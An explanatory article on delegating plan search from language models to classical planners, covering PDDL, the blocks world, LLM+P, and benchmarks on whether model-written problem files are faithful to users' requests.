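# Delegating means-end search from language models to classical planners

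## Planning problems, planners and the language they read

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with finding a sequence of available actions that leads from a present state to a goal. This search is called means-end search. It is the mechanical form of instrumental reasoning, which means choosing an action because it serves an end. A classical planner is a program that performs this search on a formal problem with known, deterministic actions.

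Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can also produce plans. Unlike classical planners, they accept requests in ordinary English, but their plans are not guaranteed to work. Researchers have therefore built systems in which the language model handles the English and a conventional program searches for the plan or checks it. How the designer divides the work affects how much people can rely on the plan, and may also affect how easily they can control the agent that carries it out.

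### States, actions, goals and plans

The usual teaching example is the blocks world, a table with some blocks on it and a robot hand that can hold one block at a time. Slaney and Thiébaux, in *Blocks World*, concede that it has little practical use, but planning researchers have used it more than any other example since the 1960s because it is so clear. The smallest interesting case has two blocks, with red on blue and blue on the table, and the user wants blue on red instead. Kagitha, Sun and colleagues (2026) use this case in *Unifying Inference-Time Planning Language Generation* as their illustration, and it is small enough to work through in full.

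A state is a list of the facts that hold at one moment. The example starts with four facts: red is on blue, blue is on the table, red is clear (nothing stands on it) and the hand is empty. Any fact missing from the list counts as false, so blue is not clear.

An action changes the state. Its preconditions are the facts that must hold before it can be performed, and its effects are the facts that it makes true or false. Taking red off blue requires that the hand is empty, red is on blue and red is clear. Afterwards, red is in the hand and blue is clear. A goal is a condition on the final state, but it need not describe that state completely. The goal "blue is on red", for example, doesn't specify whether the hand is empty. A plan is a sequence of actions in which each action's preconditions hold when it is performed and the goal holds at the end.

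Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, gives the formal version. A problem consists of a set of conditions P that can be true or false, a set of actions O, an initial state I and a goal G. A state S is the subset of P that is true at the moment. If the preconditions of an action a hold in S, the next state is

S′ = (S ∪ add(a)) \ del(a)

where add(a) contains the facts that the action makes true and del(a) those that it makes false. A plan solves the problem if applying this rule from I, one action after another, ends in a state that satisfies G.

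Classical planning makes a set of simplifying assumptions, which Helmert and Röger (2025) list in *Planning and Optimization*. The planner knows the whole state, each action has exactly one outcome, no other agent interferes, the world changes in discrete steps, and planning finishes before acting begins. They call this the easy case. Few real settings meet all of these conditions.

### PDDL and its two files

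In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues developed the Planning Domain Definition Language, PDDL, mainly so that the entrants to the International Planning Competition could run on the same problems. It became the standard input language of classical planners. A problem in PDDL comes in two parts. The domain file lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects, and it stays the same for every task of one kind. For the blocks world it can look like this:

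```
(define (domain two-handed-out-blocks)
  (:predicates (on ?x ?y) (on-table ?x) (clear ?x)
               (holding ?x) (hand-empty))

  (:action unstack
    :parameters (?x ?y)
    :precondition (and (hand-empty) (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x))
    :effect (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y) (not (on ?x ?y))
                 (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))

  (:action put-down
    :parameters (?x)
    :precondition (holding ?x)
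    :effect (and (on-table ?x) (clear ?x) (hand-empty)
                 (not (holding ?x))))

  (:action pick-up
    :parameters (?x)
    :precondition (and (hand-empty) (on-table ?x) (clear ?x))
    :effect (and (holding ?x) (not (on-table ?x))
                 (not (clear ?x)) (not (hand-empty))))

  (:action stack
    :parameters (?x ?y)
    :precondition (and (holding ?x) (clear ?y))
    :effect (and (on ?x ?y) (clear ?x) (hand-empty)
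                 (not (holding ?x)) (not (clear ?y)))))
```

The words with a question mark are variables that the planner replaces with objects, so a single entry for `unstack` covers every pair of blocks. Both `pick-up` and `unstack` need an empty hand and leave it full, so the hand can hold only one block at a time without a separate rule for this limit.

The problem file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal of one particular task:

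```
(define (problem reverse-red-and-blue)
  (:domain two-handed-out-blocks)
  (:objects red blue)
  (:init (on red blue) (on-table blue) (clear red) (hand-empty))
  (:goal (on blue red)))
```

Neither file contains a plan or any hint of one, and the names in them have no meaning for the planner. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) replaced every name in their test problems with a random string. This makes no difference to a classical planner, because it works only with the pattern of preconditions and effects. For the same reason, a planner would accept a domain file in which the hand could pull a block from the bottom of a stack, and would use that action.

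### How a planner finds the plan

The most direct method is forward search, which starts in the initial state and works towards the goal. *The State Space and Forward-Chaining State Space Search* (Kvarnström, 2018) presents it as a loop. The planner keeps a list of states it has reached but not yet explored, each with the actions that lead there. It takes one state off the list. If the goal holds there, the planner returns the actions and stops. Otherwise it finds every action whose preconditions hold, computes the state each produces, and adds the new states to the list.

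With two blocks, the planner has little to explore. In the initial state, the only applicable action is to unstack red, because the hand cannot pick up blue while red is on top of it. After that, there are always two applicable actions, and one of them undoes the previous step, returning to a state that the planner has already seen and can discard.

| Step | Action | Facts that hold afterwards | Alternative that the planner discards |
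|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | red on blue, blue on table, red clear, hand empty | |
| 1 | unstack red from blue | holding red, blue on table, blue clear | none |
| 2 | put down red | red on table, blue on table, both clear, hand empty | stack red on blue |
| 3 | pick up blue | holding blue, red on table, red clear | pick up red |
| 4 | stack blue on red | blue on red, red on table, blue clear, hand empty | put down blue |

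The last state contains the goal, and the planner returns the four actions.

The hand can reach only those five states. The number of reachable states grows quickly as blocks are added. Kvarnström counts 22 for three blocks, 125 for four and 866 for five. For ten blocks, Helmert (2025) gives 58,941,091 in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, counting only the arrangements of the blocks and not the state of the hand. A planner that explores states in order of their distance from the start soon cannot finish in any practical time. For 400 blocks on a table and a tall tower as the goal, Kvarnström calculates that the search would take more than 10^1620 years, even if every particle in the universe were a processor that checked 10^20 states a second.

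Practical planners therefore use a heuristic, a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal, to decide which state to explore next. The planner computes the estimate from the two files, without human advice. One traditional method is to assume that actions never make a fact false and count the steps of a plan under that assumption. In the two-block problem, the estimate for the initial state is three, one less than the actual number of steps, because the hand still counts as empty after lifting red and can pick up blue at once. The estimate is also three with red in the hand, two with both blocks on the table, and one with blue in the hand. At each choice, the state nearer the goal has the lower estimate, so the planner goes directly to the solution. On harder problems, a misleading estimate can make the planner waste time exploring the wrong states, but any plan it returns is still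 valid.

Fast Downward, the planner that appears most often in work with language models, relies on such estimates. *The Fast Downward Planning System* (Helmert, 2011) describes how the planner breaks a problem into a hierarchy of smaller ones to compute its own heuristic, and can combine several heuristics in one search.

No heuristic makes every problem easy. Bylander proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete in propositional STRIPS, the simple formalism behind PDDL with objects already substituted for the variables. PSPACE is the class of problems that can be solved with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, with no limit on time. The complete problems are the hardest in the class, and computer scientists generally assume, though nobody has proved it, that no fast method exists for all of them. Part of the difficulty is that n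 facts allow 2^n states. The shortest plan can be exponentially long, but it always has fewer than 2^n steps, since a longer plan would visit some state twice and the steps between the two visits could be removed. Bylander's result holds even if every action has at most two preconditions and two effects.

This is a worst-case result, and particular domains can be much easier. In the blocks world, one can always put every block on the table and then build the required towers from the bottom up. Finding the *shortest* plan is NP-complete even there, as Helmert notes in his course.

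### Soundness, completeness and optimality

Planning researchers judge a search method by its guarantees. It is sound if every plan it returns is valid in the formal model. It is complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists in that model. It is optimal if every plan it returns has the lowest possible total cost, which means the fewest actions when all actions cost the same.

A planner can be sound without being complete. Forward search is always sound, because it builds plans only from applicable actions and stops only where the goal holds, but whether it is complete depends on its search order. A search that always follows the first applicable action might pick up red and put it down again forever. Nau notes in his lecture slides that checking for repeated states prevents this in classical planning, where the number of states is finite. Breadth-first search, which tries shorter plans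 before longer ones, is complete without such a check, but its memory use grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

A sound and complete planner can still return a plan with unnecessary steps. After putting red down, the hand could pick it up and put it down again before turning to blue. That six-step plan is valid even though two of its steps are unnecessary, and many users do not mind such plans. LAMA, a planner also available as a built-in configuration of Fast Downward, looks for a valid plan without guaranteeing the shortest, and researchers often compare language models against it.

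Even a complete planner needs enough time and memory to find a plan. Corrêa and colleagues gave LAMA 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory for each of 360 difficult tasks, and it solved 204. When a planner runs out of time, the user does not learn whether a plan exists.

Checking a plan, unlike finding one, requires no choice between alternatives, so the work grows with the length of the plan and not with the number of states. A verifier takes the two PDDL files and a finished plan. Starting from the initial state, it tests each action's preconditions and applies its effects in turn, then tests the goal at the end. Given the plan "pick up blue, stack blue on red", it would stop at the first action, because blue is not clear. Given only the first three steps of the correct plan, it would find every action executable but the goal unmet. The standard verifier for PDDL is VAL, by Maria Fox, Richard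 Howey and Derek Long. Helmert and Röger have their students run it even on the output of Fast Downward, as an independent check against mistakes in the planner.

### What a language model does instead

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It writes an answer by making that prediction repeatedly, each time taking into account what it has written so far. In direct planning, the model writes the plan itself in this way. Nothing in the procedure forces it to check an action's preconditions before writing the action, although it may well keep track of where the blocks are, and developers now train models specifically on problems that need reasoning.

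A plan that a language model writes directly can read well and still fail. In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a problem with five blocks and the rule that no block may carry more than one other. GPT-4 replied with six numbered moves, but the second put block b3 on b5 and the fourth put b2 on b5 as well, which broke the rule. Models have improved greatly since then, and Corrêa and colleagues found the strongest of them competitive with prize-winning planners. They still checked every plan with VAL and discarded the ones that failed, since direct planning is neither sound nor complete.

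There are two obvious ways to restore the missing guarantee. In LLM+P, the language model serves as a formalizer, which translates the user's request into PDDL and leaves the search to a planner. In LLM-Modulo, the model proposes a plan, and verifiers accept or reject it. For the two blocks, a formalizer would write the problem file above and no actions. Under LLM-Modulo, the model would have to come up with "unstack red" itself, and a program such as VAL would test whether the hand can do it.

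## LLM+P: the language model translates, the planner searches

Liu and colleagues motivate LLM+P by comparing planning with arithmetic. They argue that a language model doesn't need training on every possible sum, because it can pass the sum to a calculator. Classical planners also return correct answers, so the model only has to state the problem in PDDL, the language they accept. Liu and colleagues treat this as translation into another foreign language, which language models do well. They think the same approach would work for any class of problems that has a sound and complete solver.

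### The pipeline and its assumptions

LLM+P takes a task in English and returns a plan in English:

1. The user describes the objects, the situation at the start and what should be true at the end.
2. The language model writes a PDDL problem file from this description.
3. A classical planner reads the problem file together with an existing domain file and searches for a plan.
4. The language model turns the planner's list of actions back into ordinary sentences.

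The language model needs no extra training to do the translation. An early version of the system used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the later one used GPT-4.

Something outside the pipeline also has to notice that a conversation has turned into a planning problem and start the pipeline. Liu and colleagues assume that the chatbot knows when to do this and leave the question to future research.

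LLM+P also requires a human expert to write a domain file for each kind of task. The paper calls it reasonable, for example, to tell a robot bartender which actions it can take and let it work out how to make a new cocktail from the available ingredients. Later researchers tried to remove this requirement. In *Leveraging Environment Interaction for Automated PDDL Translation and Planning* (2024), for instance, a language model writes the domain file as well and revises it using feedback from the environment.

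Finally, the prompt has to contain one example translation, with an English description of a simple task from the same domain followed by the correct problem file. Language models can often learn a format from a single example in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning.

### Five blocks, with and without the example

The five-block problem that GPT-4 failed to solve when planning directly also shows why the worked example of a translation matters. The blocks start in one tower, ordered b5, b3, b4, b2, b1 from top to bottom. The user wants b1 on b2, b4 on b1 and b3 on b5.

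Liu and colleagues first gave GPT-4 only the description and an instruction to write the problem file. The result looked like proper PDDL, and the goal was correct. But GPT-4 wrote the empty hand as `(empty)`, a predicate missing from the domain file, and left out that b1 is on the table.

Either mistake alone makes the problem unsolvable. The fact that the hand is empty must have the name used in the domain file, because without that fact no action is applicable in the initial state. If only b1's position is missing, some actions are still applicable at first, but the planner cannot reach the goal, which requires b1 to move. Omitted facts count as false, so b1 is neither on the table nor on another block, and no action can pick up such a block.

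The file probably had another fault. GPT-4 declared the five objects as type `block`, but Agarwal and Sreepathy (2024) point out in *TIC*, a later study that uses the same seven test domains, that the blocks-world domain file has no such type.

The prompt did not include the domain file, so GPT-4 could only have guessed the right names, such as the one the file uses for an empty hand. The missing file does not explain why GPT-4 omitted b1, since the description explicitly states that b1 is on the table.

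Liu and colleagues then added the worked translation, a different arrangement of five blocks with its problem file. This time the planner could solve GPT-4's file directly, and it returned twelve actions:

| Move | Actions in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack b5 from b3, put down b5 | b5 on the table |
| 2 | unstack b3 from b4, stack b3 on b5 | b3 on b5 |
| 3 | unstack b4 from b2, put down b4 | b4 on the table |
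| 4 | unstack b2 from b1, put down b2 | b2 on the table |
| 5 | pick up b1, stack b1 on b2 | b1 on b2 |
| 6 | pick up b4, stack b4 on b1 | b4 on b1 |

GPT-4's own plan also had six moves and differed only in move 4, which put b2 on the occupied b5. The planner could not make this mistake, because stacking a block on b5 requires b5 to be clear. Its plan is as short as possible, since every block has to move at least once and b4 has to move twice.

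In other domains, a model without the example could make more kinds of mistakes. One task in Tyreworld, a domain about changing tyres, has three hubs, three nuts, three flat tyres and three intact ones, but the model's file contained only one of each. It also listed the intact tyre as inflated at the start, although the intact tyres in the description are not inflated.

### What delegation added in 2023

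Liu and colleagues tested the system on seven domains common in planning competitions, with 20 tasks in each. A script wrote each task as an English description, along with a correct problem file for reference. They ran GPT-4 at temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next word, and gave Fast Downward up to 200 seconds per search. They used two Fast Downward configurations, one that guarantees an optimal plan and LAMA, which does not.

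They compared LLM+P with direct planning by the same GPT-4. In the version shown below, the prompt for direct planning also contained an example, in this case a task with its plan. A second comparison used Tree of Thoughts, a method by Shunyu Yao and colleagues in which a program repeatedly calls the language model, first to suggest possible next actions and then to rate the partial plans. Tree of Thoughts therefore also searches, but it relies on the language model both to propose steps and to judge how promising they are.

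The table gives the percentage of tasks solved with an optimal plan. Numbers in brackets give the percentage solved with any valid plan, where Liu and colleagues report it separately.

| Domain | Task | Direct planning | Tree of Thoughts | LLM+P without the example | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barman | mix cocktails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 (100) |
| Blocksworld | rearrange blocks | 15 (30) | 0 (5) | 0 | 90 |
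| Floortile | paint a pattern on floor tiles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grippers | carry balls between rooms | 35 (50) | 10 (20) | 0 | 95 (100) |
| Storage | move crates into a depot | 0 (25) | 0 | 0 | 85 |
| Termes | build structures while climbing on them | 0 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Tyreworld | replace flat tyres | 15 | 0 | 0 | 10 (90) |

Counting both optimal and suboptimal plans, LLM+P solved 97 of the 140 tasks and direct planning solved 24. Counting only optimal plans, LLM+P solved 64 and direct planning solved 13, though direct planning did slightly better in Tyreworld.

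Most direct plans failed because GPT-4 failed to track preconditions. In Barman, it reused shot glasses without cleaning them. In Floortile, it had a robot move to one tile and paint another that was not next to it. In Storage and Termes, it broke the rule that a robot cannot unload something onto its own position. The example plan rarely helped unless it could serve as a template for the new task.

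Tree of Thoughts did even worse, mostly because it called the model so many times that it ran out of time. Liu and colleagues found that GPT-4 ranked partial plans reasonably well but often did not recognise whether a plan had reached the goal, which a classical planner can check trivially.

Without the example, GPT-4 had to guess the names, and a single wrong name is enough to spoil a file, as the five-block case shows. The zeros in the column without the example therefore do not mean that GPT-4 understood nothing about the tasks.

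These scores show how much adding a planner improved the 2023 version of GPT-4 over the same model alone. Current models plan far better on their own, so the gap would probably be smaller today.

### Translation errors and search limits

When LLM+P fails, either GPT-4 wrote a bad file or Fast Downward ran out of time. In Barman, the optimal configuration ran out of time on all but four of the 20 tasks. GPT-4's files were solvable, since LAMA found a valid plan for all 20. To guarantee an optimal plan, a planner has to prove that no better one exists, which can take far longer than finding a plan that works. Tyreworld shows nearly the same pattern, with optimal plans for two tasks and valid plans for 18.

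Liu and colleagues report that most of LLM+P's failures came from faulty problem files. In Floortile, their example, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles are next to each other. Without those facts, the robots cannot move from one tile to the next, so the planner correctly finds no solution.

Agarwal and Sreepathy provide a check on this division. They repeated the translation step on the same tasks and compared each file with the correct one, without running a planner. In all three runs, GPT-4 wrote a correct file for every Barman task and for none of the Floortile tasks, which fits the explanation above. On average, its files were correct for 95% of tasks in Grippers, 88% in Blocksworld and 72% in Tyreworld.

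The results for Termes and Storage are harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated 53% of the Termes tasks correctly, but LLM+P had solved only 20%, which suggests that the time limit prevented some solutions there as well. In Storage, only 40% of the files were correct, but LLM+P had solved 85% of the tasks. Agarwal and Sreepathy's comparison rejects a file for one missing fact, even if the planner can find a good plan without it. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4 between the two experiments, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

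Floortile is difficult to translate because its descriptions leave many facts unstated. One task has two robots on a floor of 15 tiles, arranged in five rows and three columns. The description lists the tiles in each row and names the tile each robot stands on. The problem file must also include 44 facts about which tiles are directly above, below, left or right of each other, and 13 facts about which tiles are clear. A person can see all this from the layout, but GPT-4 had to write out every fact.

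Agarwal and Sreepathy solved the problem with TIC, a system in which the language model records only the facts stated in the description and a logic program derives the rest from rules such as "a tile is clear if no robot is on it". With GPT-4 and one worked example per domain, TIC produced correct files for every task in all seven domains, including Floortile. This is good evidence that the earlier errors came mainly from implied facts rather than from misreading the request. The drawback is that someone has to write the rules for each domain in addition to the domain file.

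The original method also depended heavily on wording. Agarwal and Sreepathy had GPT-3.5 paraphrase all the descriptions but left the worked examples unchanged. GPT-4's direct translations were all correct in Blocksworld and, as before, in Barman, but no files were correct in the other five domains. In Grippers the score fell from 95% to zero. They do not explain these failures, but one recurring error could account for them, because a single wrong fact is enough to fail a file. The main experiment may still overstate how well the method would work for real users, whose wording would vary more than that of the examples and test tasks, which a script wrote in the same phrasing.

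### A robot that tidies up

Liu and colleagues also tried LLM+P on a real robot with one gripper. The user asked it to take a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and to throw away an empty soup can from the side table. The prompt gave the distances between these places, and GPT-4 copied them into the problem file along with an instruction for the planner to minimise total cost.

The side table and the recycling bin lie on the way to the pantry. In the planner's solution, the robot carries the bottle to the side table, puts it down, drops the can into the bin, picks the bottle back up and continues to the pantry, for a total cost of 22. When GPT-4 planned directly, it sent the robot to the pantry with the bottle first and then back for the can, for a total cost of 31.

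GPT-4 did not break any rule, and many people would tidy up in the same order. The planner did better because it compared the alternatives and found that putting the bottle down halfway saves a trip. The demonstration covered only one request, so it illustrates the method but gives little evidence of how often such savings would occur.

### What the language model still decides

LLM+P takes the search away from the language model, but the model keeps a good deal of influence over the outcome. For the tidying robot, the work divides as follows:

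| Decision | Who or what makes it |
|---|---|
| Whether to start the pipeline | the chatbot, by assumption |
| Which actions exist, and what they require and change | the human expert, in the domain file |
| Which objects the task involves | the language model |
| Which facts hold at the start | the language model |
| Which facts must hold at the end | the language model |
| Which cost to minimise, if any | the language model |
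| Which actions to take, and in what order | the planner |
| Whether a sequence of actions reaches the goal | the planner |
| How to describe the plan to the user | the language model |

GPT-4 no longer chooses any action, so it cannot skip a precondition, stop before the goal holds, or decide whether the robot visits the side table or the pantry first. If the planner finds no plan, GPT-4 has no opportunity to make one up. Subbarao Kambhampati, who developed LLM-Modulo, thinks such designs make too little use of the knowledge in language models.

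Most of the model's remaining decisions are about the task itself. The user states the goal in English, but the planner works only with the version in the problem file. If GPT-4 had written that the soup can belongs in the pantry, the planner would have found an optimal plan for putting it there. The model also translates the finished plan back into English, and LLM+P does not check that the sentences match the actions.

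## When a solvable problem is not the problem the user set

In LLM+P, the planner works on the problem file that the language model writes. The file is parseable if it follows the grammar of PDDL, which lets a planner read it. It is solvable if a planner finds a plan for it, and faithful if it states the task the user described. A planner can solve a file that misstates the user's task. A faithful file is usually solvable, unless the user asked for something impossible.

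### How the two-block problem can go wrong

In the two-block example, red stands on blue and the user wants blue on red. The correct goal is `(on blue red)`, because the first argument names the upper block. Suppose the model swaps the arguments and writes `(on red blue)`. The file still parses, and the problem is solvable because the goal already holds in the initial state. The planner correctly returns an empty plan, which leaves the user's blocks where they were. VAL would accept that plan if it received the same two files.

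Other mistakes in the same two files have different consequences:

| Mistake | Result from the planner | On the real table |
|---|---|---|
| A closing bracket is missing | syntax error | no plan to carry out |
| The initial state lacks `(hand-empty)` | no plan, because no action is applicable | no plan to carry out |
| `unstack` lacks the effect `(clear ?y)` | no plan, because blue never becomes clear | no plan to carry out |
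| The goal is `(on red blue)` | empty plan | red stays on blue |
| The initial state has both blocks clear and on the table | pick up blue, stack blue on red | the hand cannot pick up blue, because red is on it |
| `pick-up` lacks the precondition `(clear ?x)` | pick up blue, stack blue on red | the hand cannot pick up blue, because red is on it |

The first three mistakes at least show the user that something is wrong, but the other three lead the planner to return a valid plan for a different problem.

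In the simple form of PDDL used here, preconditions and goals can only require facts to be true, so it is fairly predictable whether an error will make the problem harder or easier. If the model omits a fact about the initial state, or omits that an action makes some fact true, fewer plans are valid. The planner may find none, as in Floortile, where GPT-4 left out which tiles are next to each other. Any plan it does find will also work with the missing fact restored. If the model omits part of the goal, a precondition, or the fact that an action makes something false, every correct plan remains valid, but incorrect plans may become valid too, and the planner's output won't show that anything is missing.

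### Two tests and their blind spots

Researchers test whether a file is faithful by comparing it with a reference, a correct PDDL version of the same task prepared by a person or a script.

One method is to run the plan in the reference model. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) had a planner solve the files the language model wrote, then used VAL to check the plan against the reference files. This test catches all three silent mistakes in the table. The empty plan leaves the reference goal unmet, and the reference domain file does not allow the hand to pick up blue first. The test also allows the language model to describe the task in its own way, as long as the plan works.

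However, this test covers only one plan. Suppose the user wants both blocks on the table and the model writes only `(on-table red)`. The planner unstacks red from blue and puts it on the table. Blue was already there, so the plan passes, although half the goal is missing. If blue had started on top of red, the same incomplete goal would already have been true, and the planner would have returned an empty plan.

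The other method compares the files themselves. A comparison of the text would be useless, since one task can have many correct descriptions. Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Planetarium*, therefore define when two problem files with the same domain file are equivalent. There must be a one-to-one mapping f between the facts of the two problems such that

f(I₁) = I₂ and f(G₁) = G₂

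where I is the initial state and G is the set of all states that satisfy the goal. The mapping must also turn the possible states and actions of one problem into those of the other. In practice, this means finding a way to rename the objects, so a file that calls the blocks `b1` and `b2` can still match the reference.

Their program does this in three steps:

1. It turns each file into a graph with a node for every object and every fact. Lines connect each fact to its objects and record their order, so `(on blue red)` and `(on red blue)` produce different graphs.
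2. It completes both goals by adding every fact that must be true whenever the goal holds. With two blocks, blue can only be on red if red is on the table, blue is clear and the hand is empty. A goal that lists all four facts therefore means the same as `(on blue red)` alone.
3. It looks for a renaming of the objects that makes the two graphs identical. With the swapped goal there is none, because the initial state already determines which block is which.

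Sometimes the user doesn't care which objects end up where, as in a request for a tower of three blocks. The program then compares the initial states and the goals separately and accepts any choice of blocks.

Zuo and colleagues prove that the program accepts a file exactly when it is equivalent to the reference. It would reject `(on-table red)` in the example above, because that goal also permits states where blue is not on the table. But the second step needs handwritten rules for each domain, and they wrote them only for Blocksworld, Gripper and a simplified Floortile. The program also cannot check a domain file, because it assumes that both problems use the same one.

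Both tests depend on the quality of the reference. If a request is ambiguous, the reference contains only one reading of it, and a file based on another reasonable reading may fail. Neither test is available in ordinary use, because a user who already had a correct PDDL version would not need a language model to write one.

### Planetarium: 94% solvable, 25% correct

Zuo and colleagues generated the *Planetarium* benchmark from templates. It contains 145,918 English descriptions, each paired with a correct problem file. Some descriptions list every fact, such as which block is on which. Others only summarise the arrangement, for instance by asking for each stack to be turned upside down. The language model receives the description and the domain file and must write the problem file without a worked example.

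GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote parseable files for 96.1% of the test problems and solvable files for 94.4%, but only 24.8% were equivalent to the reference. Checking only whether the planner succeeded would have made GPT-4o seem to have nearly mastered the task. Summarised descriptions and large problems were especially difficult. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B, a smaller Google model that Zuo and colleagues had trained on part of the benchmark.

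Some of the gap comes from unnecessary type declarations rather than misunderstood requests. The benchmark's domain files for Blocksworld and Gripper have no object types, but the models kept declaring them, as GPT-4 probably did in the five-block example. Zuo and colleagues think the models relied on versions of these domains from their training data. Accuracy rose considerably when the comparison ignored types. A file with an unnecessary type can still describe the right blocks in the right places, so the 24.8% figure understates how often GPT-4o understood the task.

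Zuo and colleagues list LLM+P among the studies that relied on whether a planner could solve the generated problem. If that is right, some of the 97 tasks counted as solved in that experiment may have been different problems from the ones described. This seems most likely in the Storage domain, where LLM+P solved far more tasks than GPT-4 later translated correctly, though the missing facts may have been harmless.

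### When the model also writes the domain file

*Planetarium* and LLM+P both assume that a human expert has written the domain file. Huang and Zhang instead had models write both the domain file and the problem file, given only the names and parameters of the actions. They used 100 problems per domain. For Blocksworld and Logistics, a domain about moving packages by truck and plane, they described the tasks in three ways. The heavily templated version is nearly PDDL in English and lists every precondition and effect. The moderately templated version is easier to read but still explains, for example, what "clear" means. GPT-4o wrote the natural version, and Huang and Zhang checked that it contained enough information for a person to solve the problem.

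The table shows the number of tasks out of 100. A plan is correct if it works in the reference model.

| Model and domain | Wording | Solvable files | Correct plans with a planner | Correct plans by direct planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Blocksworld | heavily templated | 89 | 89 | 29 |
| | moderately templated | 77 | 67 | 35 |
| | natural | 64 | 60 | 33 |
| GPT-4o, Logistics | heavily templated | 33 | 13 | 0 |
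| | moderately templated | 34 | 13 | 0 |
| | natural | 20 | 2 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, Logistics | heavily templated | 64 | 64 | 22 |
| | moderately templated | 73 | 73 | 22 |
| | natural | 51 | 9 | 12 |

In Blocksworld, GPT-4o did much better with a planner than alone, however the problem was worded, and most of its solvable files led to correct plans. The results for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, show that solvable files don't always lead to correct plans. In Logistics, every plan the planner found from templated descriptions was correct. With natural descriptions, it found 51 plans, of which 42 were wrong.

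The natural descriptions are closest to what a real user would write. Anyone who could write the heavily templated version would already know how PDDL works, so the high scores in those rows are weak evidence of performance in ordinary use.

The planner did not help every model. In Blocksworld with natural wording, DeepSeek-R1 found 91 correct plans directly and 81 through PDDL. For OpenAI's o3-mini, the figures were 87 and 68. But OpenAI's o1-preview found 91 correct plans with the planner and 82 without it. In Barman, the most complicated of the four domains, no model wrote more than a couple of usable pairs of files.

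Huang and Zhang also tested Blocksworld with all the names replaced by nonsense words. Picking up a block, for example, became "attack". GPT-4o found no correct plans directly but 70 out of 100 through PDDL. It could apparently translate rules with nonsensical names if the description spelled the rules out.

#### Where the errors are

Huang and Zhang examined 20 failures for each of several models. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, made syntax errors in all 20 Blocksworld cases. The open models often wrote `:preconditions` instead of PDDL's `:precondition`.

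GPT-4o rarely made mistakes of this kind. In Blocksworld with natural wording, 18 of its 20 failures involved the problem file and two involved the domain file. Huang and Zhang had expected the problem file to be easier. Their explanation is that a natural description might say that a block is on top of a stack without adding that the block is clear. A person knows this without being told, but the model often left it out. GPT-4 had the same difficulty with implied facts in Floortile.

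In Logistics, all 20 of GPT-4o's failures involved the domain file. Seventeen had wrong preconditions and nine had wrong effects. Such mistakes matter more than mistakes in a problem file because every task of the same kind uses the same domain file. If `pick-up` in a block-stacking domain, for example, lacks the precondition that the block must be clear, the hand can pull blocks out from the bottom of any stack in any later problem. Running VAL on the model's own files would not reveal the error, since VAL would check the plan against the same faulty definition.

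The language model therefore also specifies what each action requires and what it does, a job left to a human expert in LLM+P. The planner's guarantee then applies to the actions as the model describes them.

#### Correcting the actions before anyone uses them

In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Valmeekam and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write the actions in PDDL, used a validator to find formal errors, and then asked people to correct the content before any planning began. These people did not need to know PDDL, because GPT-4 translated the actions into English for them and revised the file based on their comments.

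Reviewing the domain file is an efficient use of human attention, because people can correct it once instead of inspecting every plan. This does not help with mistakes in the problem file, which is new each time, and reviewers can also miss errors in the domain file. A missing precondition may be particularly hard to spot, because everything written in the file is true.

### Newer models and tasks with numbers

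In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) tested models newer than GPT-4o on about 60 *Planetarium* problems, using the same equivalence check. On the first attempt and without a worked example, GPT-5.5 wrote an equivalent file for 93% of the problems and Claude Opus 4.7 for 97%. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and older model, did so for 18%.

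These figures are not directly comparable with GPT-4o's 24.8%, because the prompt and the selection of problems were different. But GPT-4.1-mini scored low with the same prompt as the other two models, so an easier test alone is unlikely to explain the newer models' results. The problem that *Planetarium* exposed has largely gone away for short descriptions in these three familiar domains, with a correct domain file.

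Rosa and colleagues found a much larger gap with PDDL 2.1, an extension of PDDL that can express quantities and the duration of actions. They wrote 60 tasks in six variants of older competition domains, and each task included something to minimise, such as the number of times a rover has to recharge. Their system accepted a file if it parsed and was consistent with the domain file, a planner found a plan, VAL confirmed the plan, and a language model critic judged the file faithful. After up to three attempts, the system accepted 93% to 100% of the files from GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, depending on the model and whether the prompt had an example, but only 7% to 25% matched the reference.

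The true share of faithful files is probably higher than that. *Planetarium*'s equivalence check does not cover these domains, so Rosa and colleagues used a stricter comparison in which the objects, facts, goal and quantity to minimise must all match once the objects have the same names. This comparison rejects some correct files. On the *Planetarium* problems, all of Opus 4.7's final files were equivalent to the reference, but only 77% of those written without an example in the prompt passed the stricter comparison. A mismatch in PDDL 2.1 may therefore be an error or another correct way to write the same task, and the study does not show how many mismatches are of each kind.

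In ordinary use there is no reference, and the critic is the only part of this system that compares the file with the user's words. Rosa and colleagues checked its judgment by hand on 24 files from GPT-4.1-mini, which also served as the critic:

| Critic's decision | Faithful on inspection | Unfaithful on inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 9 | 3 |
| Rejected | 8 | 4 |

The critic was right in 13 of 24 cases, about as often as chance. The sample is small, and the model is weak by current standards, so a newer critic could do better. In one task, a rover had to take a soil sample and recharge as few times as possible. The critic wrongly accepted a file that had the correct goal but no instruction to minimise recharging. A planner given this file would return a valid plan for collecting the sample, but the plan might recharge the rover more often than necessary.

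### Goals that the formal problem has no way to state

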